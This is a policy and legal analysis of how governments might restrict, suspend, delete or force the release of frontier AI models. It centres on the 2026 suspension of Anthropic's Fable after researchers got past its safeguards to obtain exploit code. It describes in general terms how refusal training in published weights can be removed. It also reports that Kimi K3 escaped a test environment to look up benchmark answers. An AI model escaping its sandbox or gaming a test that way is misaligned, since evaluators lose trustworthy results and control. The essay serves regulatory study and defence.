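Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

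On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. His stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

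The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect stop leading developers from releasing any new models, because no one can make a model's safeguards perfect.

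Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

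The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos, and allowed access for foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Fable stayed restricted, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the terms. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

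Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal.

### Whether export law allowed it

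Commerce had not previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. The weights stay on servers, and customers send questions and get answers. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce could also argue that some answers are controlled technology if they help someone build or use a cyberweapon. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

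Lutnick's letter treated access as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this contradicts three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that left remote use of cloud software outside export controls. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

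Commerce might reply that foreign users can distil a model from its answers, so access slowly transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States covers a program's human-readable source code but not the version a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from that version. If that possibility does not count as a transfer, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

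On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Its case illustrates Lee's objection about the supply chain, since the company played no part in the flaw but lost a tool it used.

Export law would be an even weaker basis for deletion. A developer that stores its weights securely in its own country and gives nobody access exports nothing, so a deletion order would have no transfer to prevent.

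The wider rules remain obscure. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for leading models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. When officials act on unpublished criteria and disputed facts, there is a strong case for limiting them to measures they can undo.

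### If the order had been to delete

If Lutnick had given Anthropic 90 minutes to destroy the weights, the order would have destroyed both Fable and Mythos, because they are the same underlying model. The reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards, and the eventual repair did not require replacing the model. Deletion would also have taken Mythos from the organisations defending critical infrastructure that the government allowed to use it two weeks later.

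If Fable had been deleted, nobody could have properly checked whether the order was justified. Investigators could still have read Amazon's report and tried its prompts on GPT-5.5, but they could not have run Fable again to see how far the technique went. CAISI could not have compared the old and new safeguards on the model they were meant to protect.

Besides paying to train a replacement, Anthropic would have had to repeat much of its safety testing on the new model. Government bodies, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release.

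Deletion would have done almost nothing about the behaviour in Amazon's report, since other models could do the same and a US order could not have made Moonshot destroy Kimi. The argument for deletion is stronger for Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Switching Mythos off had already kept those abilities from everyone except thieves. Destroying the weights would have kept them from thieves too, until somebody trained a comparable model.

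### What deletion adds to switching a model off

When a government suspends a model, customers can no longer use it, distill it or attack its safeguards. Deleting the model also prevents anyone from stealing it later and stops the developer from quietly putting it back into service.

The value of deleting a model to prevent its theft depends on how long the model stays ahead of its rivals. Suppose thieves have a 3 per cent chance each year of stealing a stored model. Over five years, their chance is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14 per cent. If nobody else can match the model in that time, deletion removes a serious risk. But if another developer publishes an equally capable model after one year, a later theft adds little danger, and deletion has prevented only the first year's 3 per cent risk.

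Deletion also protects against a later decision to relaunch the model. The owner has a reason to relaunch, because a suspended model earns nothing while competitors sell theirs. A new owner might be less cautious, and a government at war might want a cyberweapon it had withdrawn. Relaunching costs almost nothing if the weights are still on a disk, but after deletion it costs as much as training the model again.

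Retraining a deleted model may not stay expensive for long, because the developer still has the data, the code and staff who know which experiments failed. If the final training run cost $300 million and better methods and chips halved the price every year, repeating it would cost $75 million after two years. Deletion alone therefore delays a capability more than it removes it. The delay can still be useful, for instance if it gives software companies time to fix the flaws the model could find, but suspending the model gives them the same time as long as nobody steals the weights or breaks the order.

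To keep a dangerous model from returning, a regulator would have to forbid the developer to rebuild it. The FTC similarly barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Such a ban is hard to write for a general-purpose model. If the danger comes from a particular dataset, such as unpublished laboratory results about viruses, the regulator can order the company to destroy the data and the version of the model fine-tuned on it. But if a model is dangerous because of its broad programming skill, a ban on rebuilding it would stop the developer from making almost any competitive model.

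Banning one company or deleting its model leaves competitors free to develop the same ability by their own methods. Neither remedy removes what outsiders have already taken. A rival that collected a million of the model's answers before the shutdown can keep training its own model on them.

### Losing the means to study an incident

Suppose a model that helps control a power grid cuts power to a city. Investigators will want to know whether a user tricked it, it misread a sensor, or it has a tendency that would appear again elsewhere. Logs can show what the model received and did, but to find the cause, they need to run the model again, changing one input at a time. They should also test whether its predecessor and fine-tuned versions fail in the same way, since those may still be in use at hospitals or on other grids.

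If somebody has already stolen a model's weights, deleting the original makes matters worse, because the thief can still study and use the model but the people defending against it can no longer test what it can do. It is better to keep the original secure and use it to prepare defences.

A record of the model does not solve this problem. The fingerprint and saved answers that an examiner keeps after an ordinary deletion can help identify a surviving copy, but nobody can use them to find out how the model would answer a new question.

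The threat of deletion could also discourage companies from looking for faults. After the withdrawal, Anthropic launched a programme through which outside researchers can report ways past Fable's safeguards. A developer that expected such a report to lead to the deletion of its model's weights would have less reason to invite one. Suspension could also discourage companies, but less so, because losing 18 days of sales harms a company less than losing the model.

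### Restriction, suspension and custody

A regulator who wants to limit a dangerous model without destroying it has several options:

| Measure | Who can run the model | Remaining risk of theft | Can investigators test it? | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Approved users | High, because the weights stay on working servers | Yes | Days |
| Suspension | The developer's own staff | Still high, unless the developer also removes copies from its servers | Yes | Days |
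| Custody | Investigators with permission | Lower, if the guarded copy is offline and the others are gone | Yes, under supervision | Days or weeks |
| Deletion | Nobody, unless a copy survives | None from the destroyed files | No | Months, and the new model will differ |

Restricting access suits a model that is useful to some people but that others could use to cause harm. The government did this on 26 June, when it approved Mythos only for selected organisations. Each approved organisation adds risk, however, because an attacker could steal a password there or an employee could misuse the model.

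Suspension is the natural first response to an unclear report, because officials can impose it within hours and lift it if they were wrong. But it does little about a danger inside the company. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees but did not stop its American staff from running the models. If a model might act against its operators or an insider might misuse it, a regulator should restrict internal use too. Of the three December proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses internal use most directly.

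Custody goes further by removing the developer's everyday access to the weights. It makes most sense when the danger is serious but investigators still have work to do. It also requires the developer to delete its other copies, since securing one achieves little if the company keeps the rest, and this brings back all the difficulties of finding and erasing copies. The developer will object that it is losing its property without a final decision. The regulator should therefore set itself a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to return the model, give reasons for keeping it longer, or order its destruction.

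Deletion becomes the better choice once the investigation is over and nobody can identify a safe use that would justify guarding the weights. It may also be right earlier if no trustworthy custodian exists, for example because the developer is bankrupt and no government laboratory can protect them. The choice is hardest for a model far more dangerous than any other, because its theft would do the most harm but no other model would be as useful for preparing defences. Deleting a model that several competitors can match takes little away from researchers but makes the public hardly any safer.

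## Proposals to force the release of a model

No court or regulator appears to have ordered a developer to publish a model's weights. The case for forced release rests on a few essays, two unsuccessful lawsuits and comparisons with software licensing and competition law.

### Release as a punishment

The computer scientist Jeremy Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, objects that deletion punishes the public along with the company. In Straub's view, when the FTC has a model destroyed, it is as if the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) burned the profits it makes an insider trader give up.

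Straub proposes that the FTC require the company to release the model and its supporting materials, either to nonprofits and government agencies or to everyone. The company would first remove personal data from the training set. If it could not, only researchers would have access to the data, under restrictions, but the model itself could generally still be released. Straub would reserve deletion for models with no public benefit, perhaps with the government keeping an archival copy.

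In December 2024, the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff made a similar proposal in The Register, a technology news site. Hanff would put unlawfully trained models in the public domain, partly because training replacements would use more energy.

A broader proposal would require release even without wrongdoing. The interfluidity blog post *How to regulate AI* (2023) calls on Congress to declare that models trained on very large datasets do not infringe copyright but belong to the public. Anyone who trained such a model would have to publish its weights and enough code for a skilled person to run it, even if they had licensed every item in the training data.

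### Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

In February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging a broken promise. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. His *Complaint* (2024) alleged that the founders had agreed to keep the technology open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". It asked the court to order OpenAI to continue making its research and technology available to the public.

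The promise would have been hard to enforce. OpenAI's founding certificate, which Musk attached to his complaint, said only that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". That wording gives the company a lot of discretion. If the agreement did have a safety exception, a judge would have had to decide whether publishing GPT-4 was safe.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk wanted the benefit of its work so that xAI, Musk's own AI company, could catch up, according to Fortune (2024). Musk dropped the state case and sued again in federal court that August. What Musk wanted then changed several times:

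| Date | What Musk asked for on openness | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | An order to keep making research and technology public | Musk, who would give any damages to charity |
| August 2024 | An order to keep the founders' promises, which Musk said included mostly open-source technology | Musk |
| January 2026 | Nothing specific | Musk, who sought more than $100 billion |
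| April 2026 | An order to honour a commitment to "open research" | OpenAI's charity |

The August 2024 request is from Musk's federal *Complaint*, and the last is from *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026). By April 2026, Musk's main demands were to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. In the notice, Musk also asked the court to supervise future product releases that affected the founding commitments, but he did not ask for OpenAI to publish any particular model.

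OpenAI (2026) called this supervision "not remotely administrable", because a judge would have to police the company's business decisions indefinitely. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this objection, but it had merit. The notice did not say whether "open research" meant papers, code or weights, or how soon after training OpenAI would have to share them.

Musk's lawyer still told the jury in closing that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). DW reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

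The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The case therefore leaves open whether a promise to open-source a model is binding, and whether a court would enforce it by ordering that the weights be published.

### Copyleft licences

Some programmers argue that developers who train a model on code with a "copyleft" licence have already agreed to share the model. The best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a program based on the original must offer the source code on the same terms. These programmers count a model trained on GPL code as a program based on that code.

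The argument fails if training is fair use, as Judge Alsup held for books in the Anthropic case. A developer that needs no permission to train has no reason to accept the licence, and its conditions never apply. Even if they did, the GPL's duty to share arises when somebody distributes the program. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the answers has a good argument that it has distributed nothing. (A stricter licence, the Affero GPL, also covers modified programs that people use over a network.)

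It is also unclear what the developer would have to hand over. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. That is the weights for somebody who wants to fine-tune a model, but somebody who wants to rebuild it would need the training data and code, which may include other people's secrets.

A programmer who won on all these points would normally have shown copyright infringement. The usual remedies are damages and an order to stop infringing, so the developer could withdraw the model instead of publishing it. This makes copyleft more useful for bargaining than for forcing a release.

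American courts have not settled the matter. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking code from public repositories on the software-sharing site GitHub. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to argue about what went into the AI.

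### Competition law and the Google search case

Competition law has a longer history of forcing companies to share their assets. The nearest precedent for AI is the US government's case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on users' searches and clicks. Google appealed in January 2026.

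The order requires Google to share data that rivals can use to build their own products, but not to give them its ranking models, so it stops well short of forced release. Only approved competitors that meet security standards can get the data. The order also requires protection for users' privacy.

The reasoning in the Google case applies to few of the cases in which regulators have sought deletion. Google had to share data because its illegal conduct had kept rivals from getting enough users to collect similar data. The lock company has no monopoly, and its competitors can still photograph volunteers. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a dominant developer that had kept its position by, for example, signing exclusive contracts for data that nobody else could replace. Sharing the data would then undo the harm more directly than publishing the model.

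### The argument for release

Straub, Hanff and interfluidity give different reasons, but together they make an argument in four steps:

1. A developer should not keep what it gained by breaking the law.
2. Destroying the model wastes something useful.
3. The public supplied the data.
4. The public should therefore have the model.

#### Taking away the developer's gain

After a release, the developer still has the model and loses only the advantage of being its sole owner. Straub accepts this but argues that the loss could deter companies more than deletion does. Employees remember what they learned, so a company that has deleted a model can build another and stay ahead. It cannot stay ahead this way if its competitors have the model too.

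Whether Straub is right depends on how the company makes its money. Suppose two companies have each trained a speech recogniser on unlawful recordings, and each could replace its recogniser for $30 million, including lost sales. One is a start-up whose only product is the recogniser, and the other builds its recogniser into the smart speakers it makes.

| Company | Loss from deletion | Loss from release |
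|---|---|---|
| Start-up that sells the recogniser | $30 million | $80 million |
| Speaker maker | $30 million | $10 million |

Release would ruin the start-up, because nobody would pay for a recogniser they could download. The speaker maker would lose little, since people would still buy its speakers. interfluidity makes a similar point in response to a worry about incentives, arguing that companies like Microsoft could afford to train models at a loss because they make money from the products around them. This eases the worry about future investment, but it also means that release would be a weaker punishment for the companies best able to ignore a fine.

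Forced release raises the same proportionality problem as deletion, because the developer would have to give away the lawful parts of its work along with the unlawful parts.

Forced release may hurt honest competitors more than the offender. Suppose another lock company spent $3 million finding 100,000 people who agreed to be photographed. If a court orders the model built on the gym photographs to be released, every newcomer gets similar accuracy for free, and the company that asked permission loses its advantage.

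#### What deletion wastes

Deletion wastes a model only if the model was worth having. The FTC's own orders are evidence against Straub's belief that release would be better than deletion in the "vast majority" of cases. Publishing Cambridge Analytica's algorithm or the brokers' location products would have spread the harm, and few people would have wanted Rite Aid's system if it was as biased as the FTC alleged. Everalbum's face recognition worked, but releasing it would have made it freely available to stalkers, so many people would not consider its release a public benefit.

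The argument is stronger for a general language model or a medical model, where the unlawful data may contribute little to the model's usefulness. Even then, deletion wastes only the difference in value between the old model and the lawful one that would replace it.

Hanff's point about energy needs a similar correction, because the energy used in training is gone whether or not anyone keeps the file. Release saves energy if the developer would otherwise train a replacement, and for a leading model the saving could be large. But developers regularly train new models anyway, so a court would save most of the same energy by letting the company wait for its next planned model. Custody or a temporary suspension would also save it.

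Straub also worries that if a US company has to delete a model but its foreign partners keep their copies, the partners can use the company's own work to compete with it. Releasing the model would put American companies back on equal terms with those partners, but it would also give the model to every foreign company that never had it. If only one partner has a copy, the harm of release outweighs the benefit.

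#### Who supplied the data

interfluidity argues that large models summarise the work of a public too broad to license or pay. Even a model trained only on licensed pictures draws on the artists who influenced those pictures, so paying the direct suppliers does not settle the debt. This is a fair description of how a language model gets its knowledge, though it is also true of textbooks and encyclopedias, which their publishers may sell.

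The premise fits worst in the cases where the legal wrong is clearest, such as those of the gym members and the children who used Kurbo. They are particular people with their own complaint, and the public has no better claim to their data than the company had. Models trained on most of the web fit the premise best, but it is least certain in their case that the developer did anything legally wrong. interfluidity avoids this difficulty by asking Congress for a new rule that does not rely on infringement.

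The developer also contributed to the model. If it spent $300 million on computing and engineers, the public's contribution more easily justifies a share of the proceeds than taking the whole model. A tax could collect that share without releasing the model.

#### Why the public should get the weights

Even if the public deserves some benefit, publishing the weights would deliver it unevenly. Large models need expensive hardware, so cloud companies and rival developers would gain most, while a person with an ordinary laptop could at best use someone else's service. interfluidity concedes that authors and artists would get no income from the release, and would rely on a more generous welfare state to support them.

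Releasing the model could leave the people whose data the company misused worse off. Straub would clean the dataset before sharing it, but the weights may have memorised some of the same information, and anyone could run them without the company's filters. Even if the lock company's model had memorised nothing, release would give everyone a recognition tool that the gym members never agreed to help build.

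Straub's word "algorithm" could mean a training method or a model's weights, and releasing only the method would avoid some of this harm. A company's advance may lie in its method, such as a new way of training on blurred pictures. A court could order the company to publish a description of the method without the weights, and researchers could then test it on lawful data. But many developers use well-known methods, and their models differ in the data and computing behind the weights, so publishing the method would reveal little.

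Release also gives competitors a reason to sue. A rival that would gain $50 million from a free copy of a model could spend heavily on a weak claim over a few of its documents. Whatever Musk's motives were, OpenAI's complaint about xAI shows that a court would have to consider who was asking for release. Deletion can tempt a rival too because it harms a competitor, but release also gives the rival the model.

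Opening a model to everyone can also help people misuse it, which is a separate objection and applies even when the training was lawful.

### Legal obstacles

Straub admits that the FTC's authority to order even deletion is untested. Release would be harder to defend. Deletion is probably still allowed after the *AMG* decision because it ends the use of the model, whereas release would lead to more use. The FTC would have to argue that release discourages other companies from collecting data unlawfully, which sounds more like punishment than prevention.

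Straub's comparison with the SEC became somewhat stronger in June 2026, when the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC can take a wrongdoer's profits without showing that anyone lost money (Smith 2026, *Sripetch May Prove To Be An Empty Victory For The SEC*). But Congress has expressly given the SEC the power to order disgorgement, and that power applies to money. No US statute appears to let an agency take a company's model and give it to the public.

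The Copyright Act comes closer to allowing forced release, because section 503(b) permits "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as well as destruction. Publication would still be a strange choice, because it would make a model that counts as an infringing copy of a novel available to everyone, against the novelist's wishes. Giving the copies to the copyright owner would fit the wording better, though many owners would have a claim to a model that had memorised many novels. Forced release is also difficult under European data protection law, because publishing a model that contains personal data is a new use of that data and needs its own legal justification.

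A company would also defend its weights as a trade secret, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Publishing the weights would permanently end that value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The company could argue that an order to publish its weights is such a taking.

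The strength of that argument depends on the reason for the order. The government does not normally have to pay for property that a person forfeits for breaking the law, so a court could reject the claim of a company whose whole model came from deception. The claim is much stronger if 98 per cent of the model's value came from lawful work. It is strongest against interfluidity's rule, which would apply to developers that had done nothing wrong. Taxpayers would have to pay any compensation, which could run to billions of dollars for a leading model.

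Even much milder disclosure requirements have led to litigation. California requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has sued to stop the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it, and the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for the state would support laws that require a summary of the data, but it would have little bearing on an order to release the model itself.

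Declaring a model to be in the public domain, as Hanff proposes, would let anyone who has the weights copy them legally, but it wouldn't give anyone access to them. Companies protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret, so a workable law would also have to require publication, as interfluidity's proposal does.

The simplest legal route is a settlement, because a company can agree to publish a model that no court could have ordered it to publish. But a company will prefer release to deletion when it would lose less from release. The speaker maker would sign at once and the start-up would refuse, so settlements would tend to produce releases where companies have the least to lose from them.

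If a court ordered a company to publish a model over its objection, publication would have to wait until the appeals were over, because a mistaken release could not be undone. Ross Intelligence went out of business long before its copyright case neared the Supreme Court. After a similar delay, the public might no longer want the model.

### Paid licences, research access and public bodies

A court or legislature could share a model's benefits without publishing its weights:

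| Form | Who gains access | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | Its exclusive position, permanently |
| Compulsory paid licence | Competitors that pay a set fee | Its exclusive position, and perhaps the fees |
| Staged access for researchers | Approved researchers | Very little |
| Transfer to a public body | The body, and anyone it serves | The model, if the order makes the developer delete its own copies |

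**A compulsory licence**, unlike deletion or publication, could pay the people whose data the company used. If ten competitors each paid $200,000 a year for the lock company's model, the fees would total $2 million, or $20 a year for each of 100,000 gym members. Authors who are willing to sell might accept this, especially if their works were worth more. It would be a bad remedy for the gym members, who would get little money while ten more companies used their faces. The court would also have to set a fee and revise it as the model aged.

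**Research access** would let outside researchers use the model through an interface while the company kept the weights. They could measure how often the locks confuse brothers, or check whether the model reveals anything about the people in its training data. Straub's idea of restricted access to data that cannot be anonymised would help them find the cause of an error, though the people in that data should have a say. Since the company would still be selling its product, research access can only supplement a remedy that takes away the company's gain.

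**Transfer to a public body** comes closest to what Straub wants. If the developer must also delete its own copies, it loses the model while the public keeps the benefits, and competitors do not get a free product. However, the body would need hardware, staff and money to run the model, and would itself be using data that people never agreed to give. The choice of recipient also matters, since Everalbum's users would have had good reason to prefer deletion to seeing their faces used in a police system.

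The most promising case for a transfer would be a medical model that would be hard to replace. Suppose a company trained a model to detect a rare cancer using scans that hospitals had shared without patients' permission, and the scans were the only large collection of their kind. A court could move the model to a public hospital network, forbid its sale or any use outside diagnosis, and order the company to delete its copies. The court should ask the patients first. If many of them objected, the network could train a new model on the scans of those who agreed and then destroy the old one.

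## What forced release would do to the spread of dangerous capabilities

Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, including people who want to commit crimes with them. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools.

Suppose a stalker could use the lock company's model to identify a stranger from a photograph. If an equally good model is already free to download, publishing the company's model adds almost no risk, even though the tool is dangerous. If the free models fail on blurred pictures and the company's model does not, the marginal risk of publishing it is the extra harm stalkers could do with blurred pictures.

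Open-weight models keep improving, so releasing a private model mostly makes a capability public sooner. If the release lets criminals do an extra $20 million of damage a month, and other open-weight models catch up after five months, the total extra damage is about $100 million. This kind of estimate works for common crimes such as fraud, but it is a poor guide to a rare catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, because a single successful attempt in the first week would be enough to cause one.

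### How far open-weight models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to calculate that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind private models on 3 December 2026. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading private model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

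Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed private models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older private model was no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average would rise to six months.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models' lag was about twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

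For a judge worried about hacking, the gap in hacking skill matters more than the gap in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate of six to seven months.

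| Source | Ability measured | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

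All these estimates compare open-weight models with private models that the public or testers could use. Developers also have stronger, unreleased models, and an order to release one of those would speed up public access to its capabilities by more than these estimates suggest.

### Releasing a two-year-old model

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024. It scores 142.8 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B reached 145.8 in July 2025, and Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, reached 151.6 in April 2026. If a court made OpenAI publish o1's weights in December 2026, criminals would gain almost no general ability, because they could already download a better model.

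Lawsuits are slow, so by the time a court ordered a model's release, stronger models would probably already be public. Musk sued over GPT-4 in February 2024 and lost in May 2026. If he had still wanted its weights published and had won, the release would have been of the original GPT-4, which scores 126.0. That is about 26 points below Kimi K2.6, which had then been public for four weeks. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

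An old model can still be dangerous in ways that a general index does not measure. A developer may have trained it on unpublished laboratory results about viruses, which would give it a skill no newer open-weight model has. It may have memorised private information. Attackers could study it for weaknesses that its successors share, if the developer trained them in a similar way. A judge should therefore ask for tests of the particular model before treating its age as evidence that release is safe.

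### Releasing a model at the frontier

The gap was easy to see in the summer of 2026, when the British and American testing bodies examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading private models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading private models |
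|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts in which the model completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company. Publishing the weights of a leading private model that July would still have given attackers a capability that no open-weight model had.

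On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If a court had made Anthropic publish Mythos 5's weights on 9 June, anyone could have had roughly this level of hacking skill 148 days sooner.

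Neither model finished AISI's hardest simulated network, but by December the best models had improved. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the institute's hardest test. An order to publish a model that capable would again give attackers capabilities they didn't have before.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and trusted partners with early access can fix 150 a month. After five months, 250 are left. If a court forces the model's release at once, attackers can look for all 1,000. Users also need time to install the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

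The effects of releasing a frontier model would continue after other developers caught up. Those developers could build on the published weights or distil them, and their own next models might arrive months earlier. Multiplying the monthly harm by the current gap in months leaves out this acceleration, so it underestimates the harm from releasing the very best models.

### Why a forced release is riskier than a voluntary one

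A developer that plans to publish a model knows from the start that it will lose control of the weights, while one that plans to keep the model private can put much of its protection outside them. It can check who opens an account, watch for suspicious use, block dangerous requests with a classifier and ban offenders, but none of these safeguards apply once someone has downloaded the weights and can run the model themselves.

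The public could use Claude Fable 5, for example, because Anthropic had given it stronger protections than Mythos, which is the same underlying model. A judge who ordered Anthropic to publish Fable because the public already had it would in effect be ordering it to publish Mythos.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before voluntarily publishing them in August 2025. The company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's private o3, and perhaps slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. The results of this marginal-risk test contributed to the decision to publish.

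A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, did this with GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A judge could require the same test and delay. But a developer under a court order has little reason to do the work well, and can blame the court for any harm that follows. It may also have trained the model on material it would have left out of a public one, and the order would come too late to change that.

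Faults discovered after release are also harder to correct in open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. The developer of a private model can correct such behaviour for every user at once, but if the weights are open, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

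### How long safeguards last in published weights

The safeguards in a model's weights come mostly from training it to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily. In its own tests, UK AISI did not need to retrain the models to get around these safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but did not persist in refusing, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

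Removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training isn't much more effective, because a small amount of further training usually restores it. A court order to remove the knowledge before release would delay a competent attacker only very briefly.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a much longer-lasting safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. When they then tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. According to the researchers, earlier safeguards had seldom survived more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

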